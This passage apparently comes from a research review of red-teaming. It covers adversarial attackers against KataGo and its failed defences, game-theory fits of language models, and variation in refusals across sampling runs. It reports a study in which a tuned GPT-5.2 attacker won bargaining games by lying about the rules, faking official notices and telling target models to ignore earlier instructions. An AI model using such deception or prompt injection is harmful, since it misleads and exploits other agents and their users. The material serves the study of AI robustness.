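KataGo's developers had published old versions, so Wang and colleagues could check whether an attacker trained on a strong target also beats a weaker one. The attacker that exploited passing first trained against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's development. For much of the training, it won over 90 percent of games against both that version and the latest one. But as it continued training on the latest version, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22 percent.

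Without search, the older version lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random. A tester who used only the fully trained attacker would have reported a failure rate of 22 percent, even though random moves could produce a rate of 100 percent. The older version stopped losing to random moves when Wang and colleagues added the rule against early passing, so its failure was of the same general kind as the one the attacker had trained to exploit.

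This is the clearest case in these experiments of training against a stronger target making an attacker worse at exposing a weaker one. It resembles the earlier invented example, in which two attacks rank in opposite order on two targets. But the strong target here was far from rational, since the attacker beat it almost every time. The attacker had specialised in one version's mistakes, and it could have done the same with a weak version. Wang and colleagues found this in a separate comparison, where an attacker trained on the older version did better against that version than against the latest.

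The ring-building attacker showed a similar pattern over a longer span of KataGo's development. Its strategies that worked on the latest version also worked on the one from a quarter of the way through, but not on a much earlier, smaller network that had been the attacker's first training opponent.

An attacker's win rate can also understate a program's weakness if the attacker was trained against a different program. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo shared KataGo's weakness, but the ring-building attacker was too closely fitted to KataGo to exploit it reliably in them. Without further training, it won 6.1 percent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. It was still predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, so their replies often differed from its predictions. The Go expert who had learned the attacker's method also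 beat Leela Zero with it, and other people later used it to beat ELF OpenGo and several more programs.

Timbers and colleagues also trained an attacker that beat a Go program, and their work illustrates how much depends on the order of training. They tested it against two programs built like AlphaZero, each using 800 search steps per move. The attacker predicted the programs' moves from their networks alone, as in Wang and colleagues' less compute-intensive model. It won about 40 percent of games against one program and about 20 percent against the other. The program that lost more often to the attacker was the stronger one in ordinary play, winning about 77 percent of its games against the other program.

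Then they changed the training schedule. The attacker first faced AlphaZero with a single search step, then with 10, 50 and so on up to 800, and its win rate rose to around 90 percent. Wang and colleagues describe the same work in more detail, giving 90 percent against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent at 800 steps. By either account, these programs were far more exploitable than the first results had suggested. The targets had not changed, and the attacker improved because it practised on easier versions first. A tester who had stopped at 20 and 40 percent might also have trusted the difference between them too much.

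### Attempts to remove the failure

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which a ring was forming. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a May 2023 version won 94.1 percent of 2,000 games against the original attacker, even without search. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47 percent of its games at 4,096 steps of search, still by capturing a ring.

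In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence after KataGo had trained with it for longer, and added two defences of their own. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defended target | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
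| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 percent came from a new kind of failure. The attacker set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This brought a group that had seemed dead back to life. All the other attackers in the table still won by capturing a ring of stones.

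More search did help the defended programs. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the project by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attacker that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version won only 27 percent when that version used 65,536 steps of search. KataGo's developers then added positions from the new attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which won most of its games against the May 2024 version at the same level of search.

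#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In the second defence, the attacker and target took turns training. The target played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the improved target, and the cycle continued for nine rounds.

With 256 search steps, each target soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the attacker it had trained with. The targets also stayed resistant to the attackers from earlier rounds. But the ninth attacker beat the ninth target in 42 percent of games at 65,536 steps, after using 26 percent as much computing power as the target had.

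Another attacker had never played against the targets from the intermediate rounds. With less than 5 percent of the final target's computing power, it won 81 percent of its games at 512 steps. But it won only 4 percent at 4,096 steps, and more training didn't help. The original attacker had improved much faster against the undefended KataGo at high levels of search, so the nine rounds had made the target harder to beat, though it was still vulnerable.

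Tseng and colleagues found that later attackers generally beat earlier targets too, unlike in Wang and colleagues' results with old versions of KataGo. How much the targets differed from one another may explain this. Each of Tseng and colleagues' nine targets was a retrained copy of the one before, whereas the old versions of KataGo were separated by long stretches of training and had networks of different sizes. GPT-Red's later attackers also did well against earlier targets from the same training run.

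Three of the nine rounds could have misled a tester, because the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did fairly poorly against the targets they had trained on, which made those targets look robust. But the ninth attacker beat all three targets, even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck on poor strategies and that their targets were no more robust than the final target.

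Producing the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as retraining the targets, which limited how many attacks the targets could learn from. Searching directly for situations in which a target does badly might take less computing power. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which needs no training and keeps a varied collection of the situations it finds. However, a search program may set up situations that no opponent could bring about in a real game, a problem that attackers playing from the first move don't have.

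#### A different network and the same mistake

KataGo's developer had suggested that the fault might lie in the program's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network could learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that might fail on a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it only on games against itself, so it could not have picked up the mistake from KataGo.

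The new program reached the level of top human players, but an attacker adapted to it won 78 percent of games using the same method. Even the original attacker, which had never played against this kind of network, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 steps.

With the type of network ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely cause. A program that plays only against an opponent with its own strength and habits gets little incentive to explore positions that both players misjudge. If neither copy tries to capture a large ring, neither loses a game by misjudging it, so training doesn't correct the error. Methods that train a population of different players, or that aim more directly at equilibrium, might avoid this. Such methods have produced strong programs for poker and the board game Stratego, but neither Go team tested whether they would remove KataGo's blind spot.

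## Do language models play like rational players, and how much does a tailored opponent gain?

Language models often depart from equilibrium, even in small games whose rules and payoffs are all in the prompt. When researchers fit level-k models to language models' choices, many of the language models score near level 1, roughly where people do. Those trained to reason at length often score higher, but the same model can score high in one game and low in another. In bargaining experiments, six models performed similarly against an ordinary opponent but lost very different amounts to opponents tailored to each of them.

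### Estimates of reasoning depth

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) had six language models play 15 small games against one another, 30 rounds at a time. Four were classics such as the prisoner's dilemma, and 11 had random payoffs. The researchers assumed that a level-0 player chooses at random, then estimated the mix of levels 0 to 3 that best explained each language model's choices. The average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 under a level-k model and from 0.44 to 1.25 under a cognitive hierarchy model. Camerer and colleagues found averages between 1 and 2 in people. The language models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so the results describe an older generation.

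*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) fitted the same model of depth and noise to four language models and to people who had played the same 144 games. In each game, both players have two moves and rank the four outcomes without ties. The estimated depth was near level 1 for the people, Llama 3.1 and two versions of Qwen2.5, and 2.07 for GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Ferraz and colleagues caution that such a fit describes choices, not the computation behind them. The two Qwen2.5 versions chose almost identically, but an internal signal of which move the payoffs favoured helped predict the choices of only one.

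In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested the effect of size most directly, by staying within one family of models. Teo ran Qwen 2.5 at six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with five sampling temperatures and several other settings, for a total of 360 configurations. In the two-thirds guessing game, larger models generally guessed lower, which implies more steps of reasoning, but two sizes broke the pattern. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, well above the human average of about 37. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9, which looks like nearly perfect equilibrium play, but only in its most compressed version. Less compressed versions guessed about 39 and 45.

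Teo's other game was a public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens each per round, and each token put into a common pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player. A player therefore loses 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, so a selfish player gives nothing. Teo told the models the others' average contribution and measured how much their own contributions rose with it. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model added 0.47 to 0.70, which is close to the human range. A selfish rational player would not respond at all, so the larger models reacted more to other players without getting closer to equilibrium, although Teo counts the stronger response as greater strategic depth.

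Across model families, size is a poor guide to how deeply a model reasons about strategy. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models 30 times each in 13 one-shot games. They estimated each model's average depth of reasoning separately for each game, using a combined model of play in which players reason to different depths and deeper reasoners also choose more precisely. The table gives some of their results.

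| Model | Competitive game | Cooperation game | Mixed-motive game | Signalling game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 3.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 3.59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.43 | 2.34 |

GPT-o1 had the highest depth of these five models in the competitive game and the lowest in the mixed-motive game, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma. The small Llama model had a higher fitted depth than the one 50 times its size in 8 of the 13 games. When Jia and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to think step by step, its fitted depth rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game and fell from 3.39 to 0.27 in the cooperation game. A tester who planned for "a level-1 target" based on one game could easily be wrong about the same model in another.

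### Do models adjust during a game?

In the public goods game, people start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less over time. In the human data that Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round at every model size, although the models could see what the others had given.

Teo also varied what the models knew about the end of the game. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed end. But when the prompt identified the final round, the model still gave its usual amount at every temperature but one, even though nobody could reward or punish it afterwards. Teo concludes that these models recognise the type of game and keep the same level of play throughout. Stronger models may behave differently. Qwen 2.5 dates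 from 2024, and Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models in which some stopped cooperating in the last round.

In the *CHBench* games, Liu and colleagues found that giving models a record of earlier rounds raised the fitted reasoning level of all six. The increase was small for GPT-4o and large for DeepSeek's chat model, which went from 0.66 to 1.46 in the level-k fit. So models do use information about past play, but this comparison with and without the record doesn't show how their play changed from round to round. Letting a model discuss its strategy with another copy of itself, acting as an adviser, lowered the fitted level of five of the six.

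### One move can fit several depths

All these estimates infer how many steps a player reasoned from its moves, which is impossible if two different numbers of steps lead to the same move. Zhang and Sarkar show that this happens in a negotiation game that earlier researchers had used to test language models. In a simplified version, two players each claim part of a pool of items. Both get what they asked for if the claims are compatible, and nothing otherwise, so the best response is to claim whatever the other player leaves. With ten items, if a level-0 player claims six, level 1 claims four and level 2 claims six again, so nobody can tell from a claim of six whether the player reasoned two steps ahead or not at all.

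Zhang and Sarkar therefore require that every depth in the tested range lead to a different move. The guessing game meets this requirement, but the measured depth still depends on where the tester assumes level 0 starts. Teo's largest model always guessed 44.44, which is exactly two steps of reasoning from 100 (two thirds of two thirds of 100) but less than one step from the usual starting point of 50. The measured depth also depends on the statistical model. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest level of the six *CHBench* models in the level-k fit, at 1.13, but only 0.75 in the cognitive hierarchy fit, far behind GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

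Zhang and Sarkar then tested four newer models in four games that meet their requirement. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose exactly the right move in 71 to 93 percent of trials, with depths of up to ten steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41 to 54 percent, mostly because it stopped one step short. These models can evidently play at many depths when prompted to. A fitted level describes what a model does by default under one prompt, not the most it can do.

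The models did much worse when they had to work out the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves. Even when those moves contained little noise, accuracy was 80 to 90 percent in one game but under 3 percent in another. Against level-0 opponents, the models correctly identified what the opponent would do, but then reasoned several steps further instead of responding to it, and chose the wrong move. A language model used as an attacker in red-teaming could make the same mistake against a target that does not reason strategically.

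### An audit of a bluffing game

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined 1,855 games among seven models from their earlier study and withdrew several of its main findings.

Their central example is a bluffing game. Each player secretly receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim that reaches it. If the challenged claim was a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If it was honest, the challenger loses 2 points and the other player gains 2.

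In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. One third of the claims at each level from 3 to 6 are then bluffs. A challenge earns 1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0 on average, so the opponent has no reason to challenge more or less often. Players who hold a 1, 2 or 3 bluff two thirds of the time, but the original study compared the models with a target of 34 percent, which came from payoffs the game did not use.

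Five of the seven models gave enough valid answers to analyse. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted several predictors on 70 percent of the games and tested them on the rest. The simplest predictor used only the model's average bluff rate, ignoring the number the player holds. The last three columns of the table show the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each predictor gave to what the model did. A coin flip would score 50 percent.

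| Model | Bluff rate with a 1, 2 or 3 | Model's own average rate | Equilibrium rate of two thirds | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.9% | 70% | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.1% | 55% | 41% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63.0% | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.1% | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.2% | 54% | 54% | 50% |

Allowing for chance, the fitted average predicted at least as well as every game-theoretic predictor. The equilibrium rate matched it only for the three models that happened to bluff about two thirds of the time, and even they did not bluff with the numbers that equilibrium play requires. Claude Haiku bluffed 50 percent of the time with a 1, 82 percent with a 2 and 88 percent with a 3, although a player in equilibrium never bluffs with a 3.

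The quantal response result is weaker evidence than it looks. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's formula for the value of each move still uses the payoffs from their first version, which differ from those in the prompt, so the test rejects a noisy response to the wrong payoffs. A version with the correct payoffs might fit better, but it would also have to account for Haiku bluffing more as its number rises.

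#### Blank answers that looked like strategies

The original study limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, including hidden reasoning. Kimi K2, a reasoning model, used up the limit before answering in 99.5 percent of its turns in the bluffing game. The software silently recorded a default move each time, so Kimi K2 appeared never to bluff when it had rarely given an answer at all. GPT-5-mini had the same problem in 86 percent of its turns.

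The software's defaults for blank answers created other false profiles. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it recorded a blank answer as a betrayal, which led the original study to credit Kimi K2 with strategic timing. In an auction, the default was the equilibrium bid, so blank answers looked like rational play. An attacker built on these records would have prepared for choices the models never made.

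#### The wording of the game

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested three descriptions of the bluffing game, all with the same payoffs. Claude Haiku bluffed 58 to 59 percent of the time under all three. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 percent of the time under the original description, 67 percent under a formal one and 65 percent under a bare list of payoffs. Only the original used the word "bluff", and the other two displayed the range of legal claims more prominently, so it is unclear which change made the difference. GPT-4o-mini's departures from equilibrium therefore depended heavily on wording that a rational player would ignore.

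### Why λ is only a summary

Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated λ for the five models with valid answers in the bluffing game. The estimates ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers advise against using them to rank the models' rationality, partly because λ depends on the scale of the payoffs, so estimates from games with different payoffs are not comparable.

Sampling temperature is a further complication, because a language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as logit quantal response, after dividing the scores by the temperature. If the scores were proportional to the payoffs, halving the temperature would double λ without changing the model itself. All the main experiments ran at temperature 1. The researchers also tried Claude Haiku at four temperatures from 0.3 to 1 and saw no clear trend in its bluffing,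 but ten games at each temperature were too few to establish whether temperature affects it.

The fit also needs assumptions about what the player expects and wants. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fitted λ was 0 for all six models with usable data, which in theory means choosing by coin flip. But these models cooperated in at least 85 percent of rounds, and GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 99.5 percent. The payoff formula favours betrayal and the fit does not allow a negative λ, so steady cooperation gets the same λ as random play, and a tester who read λ = 0 as "erratic" would have mistaken a very consistent target for a random one.

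In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) collected 201,600 one-shot choices from six GPT-5-series models in games that economists had earlier tried on people. Ordinary quantal response equilibrium treats players' choices as independent, and the paper proposes a version that allows them to be correlated. The new version fitted games between AI models better overall, but the ordinary version was better for human–AI pairings that the researchers constructed from independent choices. The new version also has a separate adjustable parameter for each action of each player, which makes a close fit easier to achieve and harder to interpret as a degree of rationality.

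### What a tailored opponent gains

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, directly measured how much an opponent could win from each of six fixed models by searching for the most profitable way to play against it. A tester can't get this amount from an estimate of the model's depth or noise.

The opponent was always GPT-5.2, and the search changed only its prompt. The search began with a plain prompt that explained the game and told the model to maximise its own payoff. In each of five rounds, it wrote three variants of every surviving prompt, played each variant against the target and kept the four with the highest average payoff. Payoff was the only feedback, and the search used no judge or list of known attacks. The researchers then ran 20 new games with the best prompt and 20 with the original one.

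In their ultimatum game, two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to split 100 units. Each has a cost of 30, which is subtracted from its share if they agree, and both get nothing if they don't. A deal leaves a total surplus of 40, so an attacker can earn more than 40 only if the target accepts less than 30 units and ends up worse off than if it had refused.

| Target | Attacker's surplus, plain prompt | Attacker's surplus, tailored prompt | Target's surplus against the tailored prompt | Target's surplus after hardening |
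|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

With the plain prompt, the attacker's surplus was between 20 and 22 against every target, about what an even split would give it. A tester who used only that prompt would have found all six targets equally sensible. With tailored prompts, the attacker's surplus ranged from 39 to 65. GPT-OSS accepted 5 units out of 100 in every game, 25 less than its cost.

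GPT-5.2 sometimes held out and sometimes agreed to terrible terms. The attacker's average hides this because it stayed just under 40, which makes GPT-5.2 seem to have done best. The two players' surpluses must add up to 40 whenever they make a deal, but for GPT-5.2 the averages add up to only 26, so it must have made a deal in about 13 of the 20 games. In those deals, the attacker earned about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 lost about 20, a bigger loss per deal than Kimi-K2, GLM-4.6 or MiniMax-M2.5 suffered.

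The tailored attacker also earned more than the plain one against all six targets in three other games:

- In a sealed-bid auction for an item worth 30 to each bidder, its surplus against GPT-OSS rose from 12.2 to 29.15, so it was winning almost for free.
- In a negotiation over renting a computer chip, worth 80 to the buyer and costing the seller 40, its surplus as the buyer against GPT-OSS rose from 29.1 to 60.26. The target was renting out the chip at about half its cost.
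- In a game about jointly funding a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player, its surplus against GPT-OSS rose from 14.5 to 70, the maximum. The attacker paid nothing and the target paid the full 100.

Many of the winning messages were lies about the game. In one, the attacker told the target that the display had swapped the two players' shares, so that an offer of 5 was really an offer of 95. In another, it faked an official notice that the auction would reject any bid above 3. Wang and colleagues stress that the attacker relied mainly on negotiating tactics such as urgency and false constraints, rather than jailbreaks. In several of their examples, though, the attacker tells the target to ignore its earlier instructions, which most security researchers would call prompt injection.

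These results show how much an ordinary opponent can miss, but the plain-prompt attacker had not trained against any target, rational or not. The researchers also did not report trying the prompt found for one target on the others. Using the GPT-5.2 prompt against GPT-OSS would have come closer to testing whether an attacker trained on a stronger target misses a weaker one's failures.

#### Hardening the targets

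Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the targets without retraining them. They selected the games in which a target had done worst, had the target model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and put the rules at the start of its prompt. In the ultimatum game, every target's average surplus against the attacker that had previously beaten it rose above 0, the amount it would have earned by refusing every offer. The targets still earned only 1.55 to 9.30 on average, less than half of the 20 they would have earned from an even split.

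The attackers in this test did not adapt to the new rules. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that most hardened targets also resisted new attackers, though a minority needed further rounds of training. KataGo's defences had also looked strong against old attackers, but researchers then trained new attackers that beat them.

#### Games that dropped out of the results

Twenty games per condition are enough to detect gains this large, but not to measure them precisely when the target's behaviour varies. The 95 percent interval for the tailored attacker's average against GPT-5.2 runs from about 25 to 53. A failure that happens in one game out of a hundred could also easily not appear in twenty.

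The researchers also excluded games in which the software could not interpret a player's answer as a valid move. That makes sense in a study of strategy, but it hides some erratic behaviour. If a target usually bargains well but occasionally produces a garbled commitment, the garbled games are left out of its average and it looks more reliable than it is. The bluffing study's software instead turned blank answers into moves, which can make an erratic target look like a consistent player with an unusual strategy.

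### Using level-k and quantal response to model a target

Both models work well for building practice opponents. A tester can set the depth and the noise, calculate the best response and check whether an attacker finds it, as Timbers and colleagues did with their deliberately bad poker players. Varying the depth and noise would also show which kinds of irrational play the attacker tends to miss.

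They are much less dependable as descriptions of a particular AI system. A fitted depth or λ applies only to the game, wording and sampling temperature used to fit it. In the bluffing game, a simple record of how often each model bluffed predicted its choices at least as well. Even that record may not carry over to a new prompt, since rewording the game moved GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate by nearly 60 percentage points. Ganzfried and Sun's bound limits an attacker's error when every probability in the attacker's model of the target is nearly right, but it guarantees very little when a probability is off by that much.

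Quantal response also poorly explains the largest losses in the bargaining games. A noisy player that understood the payoffs would accept a single offer that loses it 25 units with probability at most one half, however low its λ, and it would accept small losses more often than large ones. GPT-OSS took that loss in all 20 games. Some of the winning messages misrepresented the rules, so the target may have been responding sensibly to false payoffs. Neither a low λ nor a shallow depth captures that kind of mistake, and an attacker would find it only by trying messages that change what the target believes about the game.

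## Can erratic behaviour hide failures from an attacker that learns?

KataGo and GPT-OSS failed in the same way game after game, but an attack on an erratic target may fail many times before it succeeds once. This inconsistency can hide failures from a tester with few tries, but it protects much less against an adversary who can keep trying.

### How much of a model's error is erratic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of language models' error is the same every time and how much varies from run to run. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times, then split its error into two parts:

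error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

On a pass-fail test, a model that passes with probability q has an average squared error of 1 − q. The squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), so error-incoherence is q. A model that always fails the test has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that fails one time in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9.

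The table compares two invented targets. The consistent one always fails on the same 10 of 100 requests, and the erratic one fails on each request one time in ten.

| | Failure rate with one try per request | Error-incoherence | Requests that fail at least once in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent target | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Erratic target | 10% | 0.9 | 99.5% |

A tester who tries each request once would probably rate these targets as about equally safe.

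Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But even among answers to the same question, the longer half were more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate.

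Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and a smaller share of their errors on easy questions came from variance. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and nobody was attacking them. Bias can only be measured on tasks with a known right answer. In the two multiple-choice tests, each try used different worked examples in the prompt, so part of the measured variance came from changes in the input. An attacker might learn to exploit that part, unlike variation that comes only from random sampling.

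### Refusals that change from run to run

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) looked for the same kind of variation in refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four sampling temperatures and five random seeds at each. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word, an average of 7.8 percent of requests received more than one label across the five seeds. At temperature 1, the average was 19.4 percent.

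Some of these flips came from the judge rather than the models. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers at temperature 0, but the judge labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. Many other flips were between a refusal and a hedged answer. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the flip rate over all temperatures and seeds fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent.

Larsen also estimated how often a single test would mislead. For Llama 3.1 8B, one randomly chosen answer disagreed with the majority label of all 20 answers on about 7.5 percent of requests. At temperature 0, one answer disagreed with the majority of five on 1.3 percent of requests, compared with 9.7 percent at temperature 1.

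But a majority label describes a model's typical behaviour, and a red-teamer is looking for exceptions. If a model refuses a request 18 times and complies twice, the majority label is "refusal", and a single test that ends in refusal counts as correct even though it missed a failure that occurs one time in ten. The 7.5 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how many failures a single test misses.

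Among the 454 model-request pairs that produced at least one full compliance, the median expected number of tries to get one was 2, so most of the failures Larsen found were frequent. But a request that draws a harmful answer one time in 100 has an 82 percent chance of drawing none in 20 tries, so the sample leaves out most rare failures.

The instability was also concentrated in particular topics. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label for 89 percent of the copyright requests, but for none of the 15 self-harm requests. Even when individual failures are unpredictable, an attacker can learn which inputs make them more frequent. Here, it could learn to favour copyright requests even if no single one worked reliably.

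### How noise slows and misleads training

An attack that succeeds with probability p takes an average of 1/p tries to succeed once. If p is 1 percent, that is 100 tries, and there is a 37 percent chance that the first 100 all fail. An attacker rewarded only for complete success learns nothing about which attacks are better until its first success.

In the training loop of *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, the attacker writes a group of 12 attacks for each goal, and training skips any group in which all the rewards are practically the same. If rewards were all-or-nothing and every attack had a 1 percent chance of success, 89 percent of groups would contain no success, and the attacker would learn nothing from them. The loop instead uses graded scores, which give some credit when the target engages with a request without fully complying.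 This helps if the target tends to weaken before it fails, but not if it jumps straight from a firm refusal to full compliance.

After its first success, the attacker still has to find out which attacks work best. The table shows how many tries it needs to tell two attacks apart when one succeeds twice as often as the other, using the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

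| Success rates of the two attacks | Average tries to first success | Tries needed on each to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 10 and 5 | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 100 and 50 | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 1,000 and 500 | about 23,500 |

A learning attacker can shift gradually towards attacks that have succeeded more often, without first settling which of any two is better. Many of the errors cancel out over a long run, so noise makes training slower and more expensive but not impossible. However, a tester with a fixed budget may stop before the attacker has found the better attack.

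#### Lucky attacks

Noise can also make attacks look more successful than they are. Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks 20 times each, and every one has a true success rate of 5 percent. There is an 80 percent chance that at least one attack succeeds four or more times, an apparent rate of at least 20 percent. A tester who reports the best result would then overstate that attack's success rate at least fourfold. Retesting the chosen attack and counting only the new results removes this error.

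Training can amplify luck. In the *Reward Integrity* loop, the strength of the push towards or away from an attack is

(reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + 0.1)

With all-or-nothing rewards, if one attack out of 12 succeeds, it gets a push of about 2.4. If six succeed, each gets about 0.8. A lone success therefore counts about three times as much, whether the attack was good or the target failed by chance. The training loop also penalises the attacker for drifting far from the model it started as, which limits how much a chance success can mislead it.

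An attacker has no attack to learn if the target fails on 1 percent of messages regardless of their content. Every message then has the same average reward, so training can only drift towards messages that happened to succeed, and the attacker's success rate stays at 1 percent. A tester can still detect this failure by counting, since 1,000 messages of any kind would produce about ten failures.

A noisy judge causes a similar problem even if the target is perfectly consistent. Suppose an attack causes a real failure 1 percent of the time and the judge wrongly marks 2 percent of safe answers as failures. In 1,000 tries, the attacker gets about 10 rewards for real failures and 20 for safe answers. *Reward Integrity* documents cases in which a judge rewarded an attack for a policy violation that the target had not committed. More tries will not fix such errors if the judge keeps making them,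 so the tester has to check the reported successes separately.

### Random defences for image classifiers

Much of the evidence on attacking random targets comes from image classifiers. An attacker changes an image slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Some defences add randomness on purpose. DiffPure, for example, adds random noise to each image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The classifier receives a slightly different cleaned image each time, even if the attacker submits the same original.

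Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that this can make a classifier less secure. Suppose a random classifier labels a particular attacked image correctly with probability p. If the attacker submits the image N times and each run is independent, the chance that every label is correct is

p^N

When p is 0.9, the classifier has a 90 percent chance of labelling an image correctly on one try, but only a 0.5 percent chance of labelling it correctly on all of 50 tries. A classifier that reuses the same random numbers gives an image the same label every time, so resubmitting it doesn't help the attacker. Across many such images, this classifier would label about 90 percent correctly whether the attacker submitted each one once or 50 times. The argument assumes that the attacker needs only one success and loses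 little by failing.

The researchers then tested whether randomness makes attacks harder to find in the first place. They ran a standard attack on DiffPure and measured its *robust accuracy*, the share of attacked images that it still labelled correctly. Robust accuracy was 88 percent with fresh noise each time, 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern and 83 percent when DiffPure alternated between two patterns. With three patterns, it was as robust as with fresh noise.

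The attack succeeded on 33 percent of images when DiffPure's noise was fixed and on 12 percent when it was random. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning, since it resisted the attack on 67 percent of images with fixed noise, about three quarters of the 88 percent it resisted with random noise. But randomness can also hide many failures from a tester, because someone who attacked only the random version would have found just over a third as many as someone who attacked the fixed one.

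### Averaging over the target's randomness

The standard remedy is to run the target several times at each step of the attack, with fresh randomness each time, and change the attack in the direction that helps most on average. This also works for language models, where an attacker can send each message several times and learn from the average reward. The noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

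Diffusion-based defences looked much weaker against attackers that averaged over several runs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 69.0 percent when the attacker used one run per step and 56.0 percent when it used ten. *ADBM* (2024) describes an attack with more steps and more averaging that lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from the 71.3 percent reported by DiffPure's developers to 45.8 percent. Adding still more steps and averaging did not lower it further.

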